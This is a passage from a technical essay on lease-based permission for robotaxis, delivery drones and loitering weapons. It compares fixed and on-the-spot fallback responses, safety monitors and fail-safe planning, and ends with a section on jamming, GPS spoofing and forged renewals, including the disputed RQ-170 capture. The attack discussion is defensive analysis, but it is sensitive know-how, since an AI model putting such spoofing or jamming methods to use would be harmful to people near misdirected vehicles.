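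The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Fortune (2025) quotes a resident who saw five Waymo cars crowding one junction during the blackout. If five cars are in a line and only the front one has a clear path, answering the fourth car's request first frees none of them. That approval may also be out of date by the time the front car moves, because the junction has changed. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that robotaxis were blocking one another, and he suspects that the industry's systems for ranking and assigning requests make such delays compound. Many systems treat each car as independent, so they don't account for the possibility that one answer could free five cars. At the hearing, Waymo described a new triage system for operational problems.

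Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he also wants some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, the mobile network and the roads that retrieval crews use within a minute. A realistic test for a fleet on leases would be to withhold every renewal at once, on a closed site or in simulation, and measure how long it takes to clear the last stopped car from a lane.

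### The records that would settle the question

These incidents show what stopped cars can do to a city, but they provide little evidence of how often leases would expire or where the cars would then stop. News reports also focus on mass failures and rarely mention a robotaxi that waits by a kerb for three minutes and drives off, so the published cases make stopping look worse than it usually is. No one knows how many collisions there would have been if the San Francisco cars had crossed every junction without confirmation.

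The lack of reported injuries in Wuhan is weak evidence of safety. By the same calculation as for the flight termination tests, 100 stops without an injury are compatible with a true rate of up to three injuries per 100 stops. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 injury-free stops, all in similar places, because stops on a quiet street don't show whether stopping on an elevated ring road is safe.

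To compare staying with moving, researchers would need a record of every stop that gives the place, the speed of the traffic, the trigger, the duration and how the stop ended. It would also need to list any injuries and the delay to other people, with emergency vehicles counted separately. From these records, researchers could estimate the harm per minute in a lane (r in the earlier comparison) and on a shoulder (s), and the durations would give T. Records of attempts to pull over, including the successful ones, would give the harm of moving (m).

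California already requires robotaxi companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without help. Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports but voluntarily released the blackout total. After the July traffic jam, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state to make operators share data on immobilised cars with local services, according to Lautier. The two-minute threshold would also need to be lower for fast roads, where a car stopped in a lane for 90 seconds may be in more danger than one blocking a side street for an hour.

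## Whether the response should be fixed in advance or chosen on the spot

The harm a stopped machine does depends on where it stops, which is a reason to let it choose the place. A car that always brakes when its permission expires will sometimes stop on a railway crossing, and a drone that always lands where it is will sometimes come down in a crowd. A machine that assesses its surroundings first can avoid both.

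A machine can choose its response on the spot only if its sensors and planning software work, and the issuer may have withheld renewal because they don't. A fixed response relies on less equipment. Operators can rehearse it, and the people nearby can learn what the machine will do.

A fixed response is also easier to test. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 300 successes in a row to show that a response fails less than once in 100 activations. If a drone's rule asks four yes-or-no questions to select an end state, there are 16 possible combinations of answers, and testing them all to that standard takes about 4,800 successes. Engineers can't list every case for a planner that weighs every roof, street and gust of wind, so they can only test a sample.

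Let F be the average harm done by the fixed response, G the harm done by a chosen response when the machine's sensing and planning work, and B the harm when they don't. If they have failed in a share q of expiries, choosing does less harm on average when

q < (F − G) / (B − G)

If the fixed response does 10 units of harm, and choosing on the spot does 2 when sensing and planning work and 50 when they have failed, then choosing does less harm on average as long as they have failed in fewer than one in six expiries. Most expiries probably come from radio faults, so the share may be far lower. But when the issuer has withheld permission because the cameras are faulty, choosing does five times as much harm as the fixed response.

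### A fixed rule with several end states

Designers can combine the two with a fixed rule that selects among a few fixed end states according to what still works. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) describes such a rule for a seven-kilogram drone that carries defibrillators 120 metres above a city. The triggers in this table come from the paper, and the last four columns are inferred from what each response involves.

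| Response | Trigger | Position fix | Control of flight path | Landing-place finder | Motor cut-off and parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | An outside service is temporarily unavailable | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Return to base | Communications are permanently lost, or a fault leaves navigation working | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Emergency landing | The drone cannot navigate but can control its path | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
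| Flight termination | The drone can neither continue nor make a safe emergency landing | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

A drone on a lease could treat expiry as a temporary loss for ten seconds and as a permanent one after that. If it could not control its path, it would stop its motors and open the parachute. If it could steer but had no position fix, it would look for somewhere to land. Otherwise it would hover for ten seconds and then fly home by the procedure described earlier. The designers would have to add a check that the battery has enough charge for the trip.

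The rule works only if the drone can detect which of its functions have failed. If its position fix is off by 300 metres but its software rates the fix as good, the drone will choose to return and fly to the wrong place.

NASA researchers have built a similar rule into software for small drones. Ancel, Young and colleagues describe the design in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*. An onboard program estimates the probability of several failures and matches each failure to an action. The drone lands if it is likely to have lost navigation, returns if it has lost its command link, and holds its position if it has lost contact with the mission-planning software. If several failures occur together, it takes the action ranked highest on a list the operator set before the flight, which puts landing first, then returning, then holding.

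For loss of control, the program uses a grid that combines the probability of losing control with the probability that a crash would seriously injure or kill someone. If the second probability is at least 75 per cent, a 9 per cent chance of losing control sends the drone home, whereas an 11 per cent chance makes it land immediately. Even though the rule is fixed, a small error in the estimate can therefore make the drone land on a stranger's street instead of at the operator's base. Switching repeatedly between the two responses would be worse, so the drone should keep to its first choice unless something it needs for that choice fails.

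### Finding somewhere to land with a camera

Emergency landing is the only response in the table that requires the drone to judge what is below it. Guerin and colleagues rate causing a road accident as the worst outcome, because it could kill several people. A parachute makes the drone much less likely to kill someone it lands on, but doesn't stop a driver from swerving to avoid it. A stored map of roads is of limited use, because the drone makes an emergency landing when it no longer knows where it is.

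Guerin and colleagues therefore use a camera. A neural network labels each part of the image as road, car, tree and so on, and the drone picks an area far from any road or car. A monitor then runs the same network on that area ten times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. If the results vary widely, the labels are uncertain. The monitor accepts a point only if its average road score plus three standard deviations is no more than 0.125, the score of a random guess among eight categories. A point with an average score of 0.05 passes with a standard deviation of 0.02 but not 0.03. If the monitor rejects the area, the drone tries another or, if it has no time left, terminates the flight.

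The published results come from two example images. The network did reasonably well on the first, which came from the same collection as its training images, and failed on the second, taken at sunset. The monitor flagged much of the road that the network had missed, but failed to flag many areas containing roads. The monitor took up to five seconds to check one section of an image on a powerful graphics processor. In a wind of five metres a second, a drone without a position fix could drift 25 metres in that time, so the area it had checked might no longer be below it.

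### A simple monitor for a complex planner

Run-time assurance lets a complex planner choose while simpler software limits the damage from a bad choice. It needs a trusted monitor, a switch that takes control away from the planner, and a backup controller that flies a simple recovery. The aviation standard for this arrangement is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers developers an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe, but still requires the run-time assurance components to meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment sets. A company could therefore use a planner it cannot certify, but would need strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup.

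The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone is flying towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 metres a second. If the backup brakes at 3 metres per second squared and takes half a second to start, it needs 45 metres to stop. A monitor that waits until the drone is 40 metres from the edge acts too late, even though the drone has not yet broken any limit.

Ancel and colleagues describe a system called Safeguard that applies this idea to a power cut. Safeguard runs on hardware separate from the rest of the drone and repeatedly calculates where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power. It issues a critical warning early enough that cutting the power would still bring the drone down inside the boundary.

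When a lease expires, the monitor could give the planner a deadline, which might be twenty seconds, to find a landing place and start descending. If the planner missed it, the switch would hand control to a backup that landed the drone straight down. People on the ground would know the latest time the drone could start coming down, though not exactly where it would land.

Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the approach grew out of a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force fitted the system to its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and Hook and Skoog credit it with saving nine lives. Those aircraft had pilots and no leases, but the record shows that an automatic takeover can work in service.

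Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complex one, because each is easier to verify. But the monitors can conflict, as when a terrain monitor calls for a climb while an airspace-boundary monitor calls for a turn. Hook and Skoog have the aircraft follow the monitor whose limit would have the worst consequences if violated. An expired lease could be treated as one of these violations, ranked as worse than failing to deliver a parcel but less serious than hitting a building, so the drone would still steer around obstacles on its way down.

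A monitor gives little protection if it uses the same faulty data as the planner. A stop circuit should be independent for the same reason.

### Keeping a verified stop ready

Fail-safe motion planning prepares the response before anything goes wrong. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff proposed that a car should always have an emergency manoeuvre ready to stop it without a collision. Pek and Althoff's later version, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, repeats this planning as the car drives.

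1. The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable route, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A verification program works out everywhere that those road users could legally be over the next few seconds.
3. The program finds the last point on the route from which the car could still avoid all of those places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe path to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
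5. If the program has verified both the route up to that point and the fail-safe path, the car may proceed. Otherwise it follows the fail-safe path from the previous cycle.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains by induction why a car always has a way to stop if it starts with a verified path to a safe state and takes each new step only if another verified path will follow. If the car cannot find a new path, it uses the one it already has.

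Fail-safe planning deals well with the earlier example of the level crossing, where the car's lease expired too late for it to stop short. The car would have had to start braking at least 12.5 metres before the crossing unless it already had a verified path to a stopping place on the far side. If it had such a path, it would follow it when the lease expired, even if the planner failed at that moment.

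Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe path as late as possible, because designers usually want a safety system to intervene only when necessary. A car whose lease has expired should respond earlier. If the verified path begins three seconds ahead, the car must either keep driving until it gets there or have a second verified path that begins immediately. The issuer would also have to authorize the whole path in advance.

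The more gently a car brakes, the more often it has to use its fail-safe path. While a car brakes to a stop from 15 metres a second at 4 metres per second squared, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second could move about 6 metres. At half that braking rate, the pedestrian could move about 11 metres, so the car must keep more of the road clear and will reject more routes. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise, which matches the EU's target.

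Pek and Althoff tested their method on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands, and used recordings of city traffic to measure how often the method intervened. They concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. A related study, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), reports that in critical situations recorded in real traffic, the verification kept the car to safe paths even when its ordinary planner was unaware of other road users.

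That last test is the most relevant to leases, because it shows that the method can contain a very bad planner. The test doesn't show what happens when the verification program itself receives bad data. Recorded traffic also cannot react to the car under test, so the results would not include a driver behind who brakes late or swerves around it.

### When braking as hard as possible is safe

A car that has stopped across the path of oncoming traffic may be in more danger than one that kept moving. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) shows when maximum braking is safe for a car turning right across an oncoming lane, as drivers do in Japan. It uses a method called responsibility-sensitive safety, which pairs each response with a condition. The proof guarantees no collision if the condition holds when the response begins and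 everyone follows the rules.

In the simulations, the turning car continues for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The oncoming car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Once the turning car enters the area where the two lanes cross, the oncoming driver takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Both cars being in that area at once counts as a collision.

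Suppose the turning car is travelling at 6 metres a second. It covers 1.8 metres before it begins to brake and another 3.6 while braking. If the crossing area starts 6 metres ahead, the car stops 0.6 metres short of it, and braking is safe whatever the oncoming car does.

If the area starts 2 metres ahead, the turning car stops 3.4 metres inside it. An oncoming car travelling at a steady 15 metres a second needs 32 metres to stop, measured from its position when the turning car's response began. If the oncoming car accelerates until it brakes, it needs just over 36 metres. With the oncoming car 34 metres away, the turning car can therefore brake safely if the oncoming car is holding a steady speed, but not if it is accelerating.

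The turning car could drive on instead. If the area is 4 metres long and the car is 4.5, the car has to travel 10.5 metres to clear the area, which takes 1.75 seconds. Even if the oncoming car accelerated throughout, it would cover only 29.3 metres in that time and would be almost 5 metres away. A rule of always braking as hard as possible at expiry would lead to the worse response here.

Haydon and colleagues ran 23,328 simulations, testing 2,916 combinations of starting position and speed with each of eight kinds of oncoming driver. The condition held for 2,296 of these combinations, and none of them led to a collision. Of the 620 that failed the condition, 558 led to at least one collision. The other 62 led to none, although some might be dangerous with a kind of driver that the team did not simulate. These proportions depend on the speeds and distances chosen for the grid, and do not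 measure how often maximum braking would be unsafe in ordinary traffic.

As a practical compromise, Haydon and colleagues propose a catalogue of responses, each with its own proven condition. A car could select one whose condition holds. Engineers could check every entry beforehand, and the car would still avoid stopping in the oncoming lane. But it would have to measure the other car's distance and speed correctly to know which entry applied.

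### A planner that picks its own runway

*Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes a planner that chooses both the landing site and the route. The paper simulates engine failure, rather than expired permission, in a Cessna 182, a four-seat light aircraft, near Washington, D.C. The planner ranks six airports by how easily the aircraft can reach them, the wind, runway size and the disruption to other flights. It then searches for a gliding path that spends little time near busy air routes or restricted areas.

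Tekaslan and Atkins compared the search with a simpler geometric method that joins turns and straight lines into Dubins paths. In 1,000 cases, the search found no path within its limit in 18 and the geometric method failed in seven, but at least one of them always found a path. Both succeeded in 975 cases, and in 716 of these their paths' exposure to air traffic differed by more than 2 per cent. The search's path had lower exposure in 621 of those 716, or 87 per cent.

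The advantage was smaller when the planner also tried to avoid populated areas. The search then found a path with a lower combined risk than the geometric method's in 72 per cent of the cases where both methods worked. In one case, its path scored more than five times as high as the geometric path for risk to people on the ground, because it crossed more densely populated areas to avoid other aircraft. The planner's choice therefore depends on how its designers weighed the two risks before the flight.

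Tekaslan and Atkins also limited the search to three seconds, about as long as the aircraft takes to stabilise after its engine fails. When the planner considered only air traffic, it had a 62 per cent chance of finding a better path than the geometric method in that time. When it also considered people on the ground, the chance fell to 36 per cent, and the average search took about nine seconds. The geometric method takes well under a second, so Tekaslan and Atkins use it as a fallback.

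Tekaslan and Atkins also assumed a known, steady wind and at least one airport within reach, and they estimated traffic from the flights of a single afternoon and evening. An aircraft in a real emergency might face stronger gusts or different traffic. They suggest sending the chosen path to controllers and nearby aircraft, but a drone that has lost its link may be unable to send it. They also suggest calculating paths before take-off for many points along the planned route. If controllers had the same list of paths, they could look up where the aircraft would go from its last known position, which would make the planner's choices nearly as predictable as a fixed response.

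### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on how accurately the machine perceives its surroundings. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If a camera misses a cyclist, the verification program can approve a path that hits the cyclist. More generally, as Or points out, a mathematical safety check does not establish whether the machine's estimate of its situation is valid.

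He describes a partial remedy, which is to approve an action only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the known measurement error. The warehouse robot described earlier needs 0.95 metres to stop. If its sensors report 1.1 metres of clear floor, give or take 0.2, there may be only 0.9 metres, so it should not move. The robot becomes more cautious as its sensors get worse, provided that its estimate of their error increases too.

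The proofs also assume that other people follow the rules. Pek and Althoff's program predicts legal behaviour and makes some adjustments for people it detects breaking the rules. They say that if a crash still happens, the car's owner can show that someone else broke the law, but this doesn't prevent injuries. Haydon and colleagues leave out traffic behind the turning car because those drivers are responsible for keeping their distance. A car could therefore brake exactly as the proof allows and still be hit from behind.

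Timing matters just as much. If the oncoming driver in the intersection example took 1.5 seconds to react instead of 0.3, the distance needed for a guaranteed stop would rise from 36 metres to 66. Fail-safe planning also requires the car to finish each planning cycle on time.

These assumptions are most likely to hold when a hill has blocked the radio or the issuer's server has crashed, because the machine itself still works. They are least likely to hold when the issuer has refused renewal because of a sensor fault. In that case, even a path the car verified before expiry may be wrong, since the faulty sensor helped verify it.

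### Running the same expiries with both kinds of response

None of these studies compares fixed and chosen responses to an expired lease. A direct test would simulate the same set of expiries three times, once with a single fixed response, once with a decision table and once with a free planner. The three runs of each expiry would start with the same location, speed, traffic and weather. Some expiries would include faults, and the machine's own checks would miss some of those faults.

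The researchers would measure injuries, damage and how long roads stayed blocked, as well as how often the machine failed to reach its end state before a deadline. A planner that usually finds an excellent landing place but sometimes finds none would do well on harm but badly on missed deadlines. Measuring actual harm would avoid the problem with Oktenli's rover simulation, which may have scored controllers by how well they obeyed his own speed limits.

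If the fixed response injured someone in 2 per cent of expiries and the planner in 1 per cent, the test would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but some should be done on a closed track or test range to check that the simulated sensors fail in the same ways as real ones.

The results should be reported separately for each cause of expiry. A planner could easily do better than a fixed response overall because most of the simulated expiries were radio faults, yet do worse whenever the sensors had failed. With separate figures, an operator could weight each cause by how often it occurs in its own fleet and work out which response would do less harm there.

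## Whether outsiders can trigger or misdirect the response

Anyone who can block a machine's renewals can make it stop. Radio faults and server crashes happen regardless of where the machine is, but an attacker can wait until it is over a crowd or inside a tunnel. A response that is tolerable after an accidental failure may therefore be unacceptable when an attacker chooses the moment. The four responses differ in what an attacker could achieve by triggering them.

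Longer leases help much less against attackers than against accidents. On the first illustrative radio link, lengthening the lease from ten seconds to thirty made false expiries about 150 times rarer, because few accidental outages last that long, but an attacker only has to keep blocking the link for another twenty seconds. Few deployed machines use leases, so the evidence below comes from jammed radio links and false satellite signals.

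### Four ways to interfere

Blocking renewals takes the least skill of these attacks. An attacker can drown out the signal with noise without having a key. Signing renewals doesn't prevent this, because a signature only lets the machine check who sent a message it has received.

An attacker who forges or replays a renewal can keep a machine running after the issuer has refused permission. The signature and freshness checks described earlier prevent this unless the attacker has stolen the issuer's private key. With that key, the attacker could keep renewing leases until the operator replaced the matching public key on every machine.

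An outsider can misdirect a machine by falsifying its position, without invalidating any renewal. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that civilian signals from GPS, the US satellite navigation system, are neither encrypted nor authenticated. A receiver can therefore accept a stronger false signal as genuine, and a drone returning home could land in the wrong place even though it followed its programming.

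Navigation errors can also kill people at the base. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 test flight in South Korea in which an S-100 drone hit its control vehicle, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military reportedly investigated North Korean interference with satellite signals as a suspected but unconfirmed cause.

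An attacker who disables the issuer affects the whole fleet without having to be near any of the machines. If a thousand drones have thirty-second leases and renew them every two seconds, they will all begin their fallbacks within about two seconds of one another. Such an attack could stop a robotaxi fleet as abruptly as the cars stopped in Wuhan. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage has not been disclosed.

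### What an attacker gains from each response

| Response | What blocking renewals achieves | What a false position adds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate power cut | A falling aircraft, or a vehicle that coasts without control | Little, because the response does not use position |
| Controlled stop | A blocked road, or a drone on the ground within reach | A landing outside the intended site |
| Return to base | An abandoned task, and the location of the base for anyone who can follow the machine | A captured machine |
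| Carrying on for a limited time | Extra running time for a machine whose permission the issuer has refused | A machine that leaves its approved route without detecting it |

Which response is worst depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to hurt people gains most from an immediate power cut, because a radio jammer can then make aircraft fall. A thief wants the drone undamaged, so a controlled landing in an empty field is more useful. Someone who has tampered with a drone's software wants more flying time, and a sixty-second grace period lets a drone moving at 15 metres a second travel another 900 metres.

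A fixed response also helps attackers because it is predictable. Air traffic controllers can use the rule to predict where a drone will go, and a thief can use it to decide where to wait. Keeping the rule secret would not help for long, since anyone could work it out by watching a few drones lose their links. Secrecy would also deprive controllers and firefighters of information they need.

### The drone lost over Iran

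The best-known claim of a misdirected return concerns an RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth surveillance drone. On 4 December 2011, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF, responded to Iranian reports of a captured drone by saying it might be an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft whose operators had lost control of it during a mission over western Afghanistan late the previous week (ISAF, 2011).

President Obama confirmed on 12 December that the United States had asked Iran to return the drone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011). Iranian photographs showed it largely intact. Iran said electronic warfare had brought it down, while US officials blamed a malfunction.

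The detailed version of Iran's claim comes from one unnamed Iranian engineer. He said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communications and then falsified its position, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. If he was right, the attackers captured the aircraft by using a lost-link return, which involved no lease.

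Most of the US experts interviewed for *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, also in The Christian Science Monitor, thought a mechanical or other failure was more likely. They doubted that Iran could find a stealth aircraft at high altitude or imitate the encrypted signals that military receivers use. One thought Iran might have managed it with Russian or Chinese help. Lawfare, a website on national security law, quoted an unnamed US official who called the claim "ludicrous". In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys also considered the claim highly questionable, although they had deceived a civilian drone's navigation.

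The physical evidence fits both accounts. The engineer attributed damage on the drone's underside to an error of a few metres in altitude, while the sceptics saw signs of a rough landing after a failure. That the drone did not return to base is also weak evidence of a malfunction, because a working drone using a false position would not have reached its base either. Thompson, an analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*, inferred a fault on this basis, saying that the drone was built to return if it lost its data link.

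Shrestha and colleagues describe the false-position attack as fact in their survey, but the public evidence confirms only the loss.

Whatever brought the drone down, its capture put information about US operations at risk as well as its hardware. The Los Angeles Times reported that the loss drew attention to an air base in western Afghanistan used for missions over Iran. US officials also feared that Iran might reconstruct the drone's flight path and identify what the CIA had been watching. A drone could protect its stored routes and keys by erasing them if it lands anywhere except its base. But if an outsider fed it a false position that matched the base, it would record a landing there and keep the data.

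### Experiments with false positions

Researchers have shown that false GPS signals can move a civilian drone. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a team led by Todd Humphreys repeatedly took control of a small drone from about a kilometre away while it was hovering, not flying home. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called this the first unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was technically feasible.

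*Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to remove hostile drones from places such as airports. Jamming usually makes a drone hover or land, which leaves it inside the area that the defenders want to clear. The team first studied how four consumer drones on automatic routes reacted when satellite navigation failed and then recovered. In field experiments and simulations, they then used false navigation signals to move all four in chosen directions. The directional error was under 3 degrees for the DJI Phantom 4 and under 20 degrees for the older Phantom 3. Over 500 metres, those errors would put the drones up to about 26 and 170 metres off the intended line.

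In another field test, researchers sent a drone false position signals and used its return function to make it land at a place they had chosen.

*Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) reports a different result from a later outdoor trial, which used a DJI Mavic 2 Pro that already had a genuine satellite fix. The handheld controller showed the false location, but the drone kept its original home position and did not accept the false signals. The researchers inferred that DJI had corrected an earlier weakness in its software. This is plausible, but a single trial of one model does not establish how other drones behave.

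Many of the tests also differ from a delivery flight. Several earlier experiments listed in the 2022 paper took place indoors or used stationary or hovering drones. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues note in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* that little is known about how drones behave under false signals in real surroundings, especially when they also use cameras and other navigation aids. The experiments therefore show that some models can be misdirected, but not how often an attempt would succeed against a current fleet.

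### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

An attacker who cannot keep a machine stopped may still be able to make it stop and start. In his Modern War Institute article on loitering munitions, which circle before attacking, Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, but regain it only after better evidence has lasted for some time. If permission returned with the first good position fix or the first brief data link connection, an enemy could influence when the weapon was allowed to fire.

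Oktenli calls repeated loss and recovery of permission "permission flapping". An attacker might prefer brief bursts of interference to continuous jamming because they can take fewer resources and be harder to trace. To restore permission, Oktenli would accept sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination of these. He does not propose one waiting time for every machine, because a weapon defending against a mass attack has less time to wait than one circling near civilians.

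Engineers have three ways to slow the restoration of permission.

Hysteresis means setting a stricter threshold for regaining a state than for losing it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 does not switch constantly when the room is near 19. A drone could lose permission when its lease expires and regain it only after nine of its last ten renewal requests have succeeded.

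With a minimum waiting time, conditions must stay good for a set period before the machine resumes. A drone, for example, might have to hold valid leases for twenty uninterrupted seconds before it continues its task. Latching, described earlier, rules out automatic recovery.

Suppose a drone has a ten-second lease and flies home when the lease expires. For one minute, interference lets only one renewal through every twelve seconds. The table compares three versions of the drone, all still several kilometres from base.

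| Time | What happens | Resumes at once | Waits 20 seconds | Latches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Interference begins just after a renewal | Continues its delivery | Continues its delivery | Continues its delivery |
| 10 s | The lease expires | Turns for home | Turns for home | Turns for home |
| 12 s | One renewal arrives | Resumes its delivery | Flies home and starts the wait | Flies home |
| 22 s | The new lease expires | Turns for home | Flies home and cancels the wait | Flies home |
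| 24–58 s | Three more renewals arrive, and each lease expires | Changes direction six more times | Flies home | Flies home |
| 60 s | Interference ends | Resumes its delivery | Flies home and restarts the wait | Flies home |
| 80 s | Renewals have arrived normally for 20 seconds | Continues its delivery | Resumes its delivery | Flies home, lands and stays there until someone clears it |

Without a waiting rule, the drone changes direction ten times in a minute. The twenty-second wait prevents this. In ordinary use on the first illustrative radio link, accidental expiries would add only about ten seconds of waiting to each hour of flight.

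However, slow restoration makes it easier to keep a machine out of service. To stop the drone from resuming its delivery, an attacker would have to block renewals for a little over half the time if the wait was twenty seconds, but for less than a fifth of the time if it was sixty seconds. With latching, one blockage of about ten seconds would end the delivery. This trade-off is a good one for a weapon, where the main danger is regaining permission to fire too early, but less so for a drone carrying a defibrillator, where the main danger may be failing to arrive.

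Existing drones differ in whether they resume automatically when the signal returns. Auterion's software leaves that decision to the pilot, which prevents the drone from automatically switching back and forth between its mission and its lost-link response. But the pilot can resume as soon as the signal returns, even if the link is about to fail again. An operator using leases could require the pilot to wait for twenty seconds of stable renewals first.

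The consumer drones that Noh and colleagues studied responded differently when satellite navigation came back. The two DJI drones automatically returned to hovering with satellite positioning, and the Parrot Bebop 2 resumed its automatic route. The 3DR Solo tolerated brief errors, but once it had entered its fail-safe mode, it did not leave that mode automatically. This is a form of latching, which protects a drone only after it has detected the problem, and the team could still misdirect the Solo, with an error of less than 9 degrees.

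The best waiting time is still unknown. Oktenli's proposal for a rover includes hysteresis and a minimum period of sustained sensor trust before the rover's authority can rise. He reports that a model checker, a program that explores a design's possible states, examined 48,751 states and verified eight safety properties. This is evidence that the design follows its own rules, but it doesn't show whether the thresholds suit a real attack. He planned to vary the thresholds and waiting time using data from physical trials. Oktenli (2026) also describes a version for drones, but its 250 runs were simulations.

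### Defences and what they cost

A fleet with several independent issuers can keep running when one fails. Suppose each issuer is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an attacker has its signing key. If these problems are independent, the number of issuers that must approve a renewal greatly affects both the risk of an outage and the risk of a forged renewal.

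| Renewals needed | Chance that outages prevent renewal | Chance that stolen keys allow a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single issuer | 1% | 0.1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Accepting a renewal from any one of three issuers nearly eliminates outages but triples the risk of forgery. All three must also refuse before the drone stops, so one issuer that hasn't heard about a defect can keep it flying. Requiring renewals from two of the three makes both outages and forgery less likely than with a single issuer. The three need separate staff, software and network connections, because issuers that share a supplier may fail together. Neither arrangement helps if a jammer near the drone blocks the signals from all three.

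Staggered expiry times limit the damage when someone attacks the issuer. Suppose a thousand drones have leases spread evenly between 30 and 330 seconds, and the issuer goes down for forty seconds. Only about 33 leases expire, instead of a thousand. In a longer outage, the drones come down at about 200 a minute, which gives operators some time to clear landing sites. But the drone with the longest lease could fly almost five kilometres after a refusal.

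A smaller spread has smaller drawbacks but is also less effective. If leases range from 20 to 40 seconds, nearly all of them still expire during the 40-second outage, but the fallbacks start over about 20 seconds instead of two. For robotaxis, staggering cannot spread the stops out enough for people to clear cars as they stop. In the earlier example, 20 people needed two hours to clear 800 cars, so some leases would have to last two hours to avoid a queue. Giving neighbouring cars different expiry times might still keep them from all stopping on the same stretch of road.

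A drone can check its position without satellites by comparing camera images with a stored map, or by dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and time. If dead reckoning is accurate to 2 per cent of the distance flown, the estimate could be 60 metres out after three kilometres, so the drone should raise an alarm only if the satellite position differs by more than that. An attacker who shifted the satellite position by 50 metres would escape detection and might move a landing from a pad to the road beside it.

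A tighter limit would catch smaller shifts but reject more genuine positions. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* notes that most defences for single drones ignore differences of up to about ten metres, because ordinary satellite errors can be that large. Cameras can reduce the uncertainty, but they add weight and work poorly in fog or over open water. A drone that detects a false position no longer has a satellite fix it can trust, so it may have to land by camera instead of returning.

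An authenticated beacon at the base gives the drone a separate way to check that it has arrived at the right place. The drone sends a new random number, and the beacon signs it, much as an issuer signs a renewal. If the drone receives no valid reply, it can refuse to treat the site as home, but it then needs enough charge to go elsewhere. Anyone searching for the base can also follow the beacon's signal.

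Storing permission locally lets a machine keep operating when new renewals are blocked. Six stored ten-second renewals would keep a drone flying through a minute of jamming. But the issuer couldn't cancel them, so the drone could also fly for a minute after the issuer decided to stop it, and a thief who captured the drone would have the renewals too. Restricting the stored permission to a flight home or a landing makes it much less useful to a thief. The signed credential for the return flight, described earlier, works this way.

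### Whether jamming creates a sanctuary

Oktenli considers the objection that if a weapon loses permission to attack whenever its link or sensors degrade, an enemy can protect its forces by jamming continuously. He replies that leaving permission unchanged would not defeat the jamming. The weapon would still have poor information about its target but would be free to attack anyway.

His alternative is the approach described earlier, in which the weapon loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other targets would require new confirmation from outside. This reduces the sanctuary but doesn't remove it, since an enemy that blocks outside confirmation is still protected from any attack that requires it. Whether the remaining sanctuary is acceptable depends on how often a weapon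 with degraded information would hit the wrong target.

Delivery companies can tolerate a jammed area more easily, because a parcel can usually wait. They have more to fear from theft at its edge. If every drone that enters the area lands in the same field, a thief can collect them one after another. After two or three leases expire in one place without explanation, the issuer should route other drones around it and grant no new leases that could expire there. With this precaution in place, a few transmitters could close a large part of a city to deliveries, although a jammer that stays on continuously is easier to locate than one that sends brief bursts.

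### Testing against an attacker

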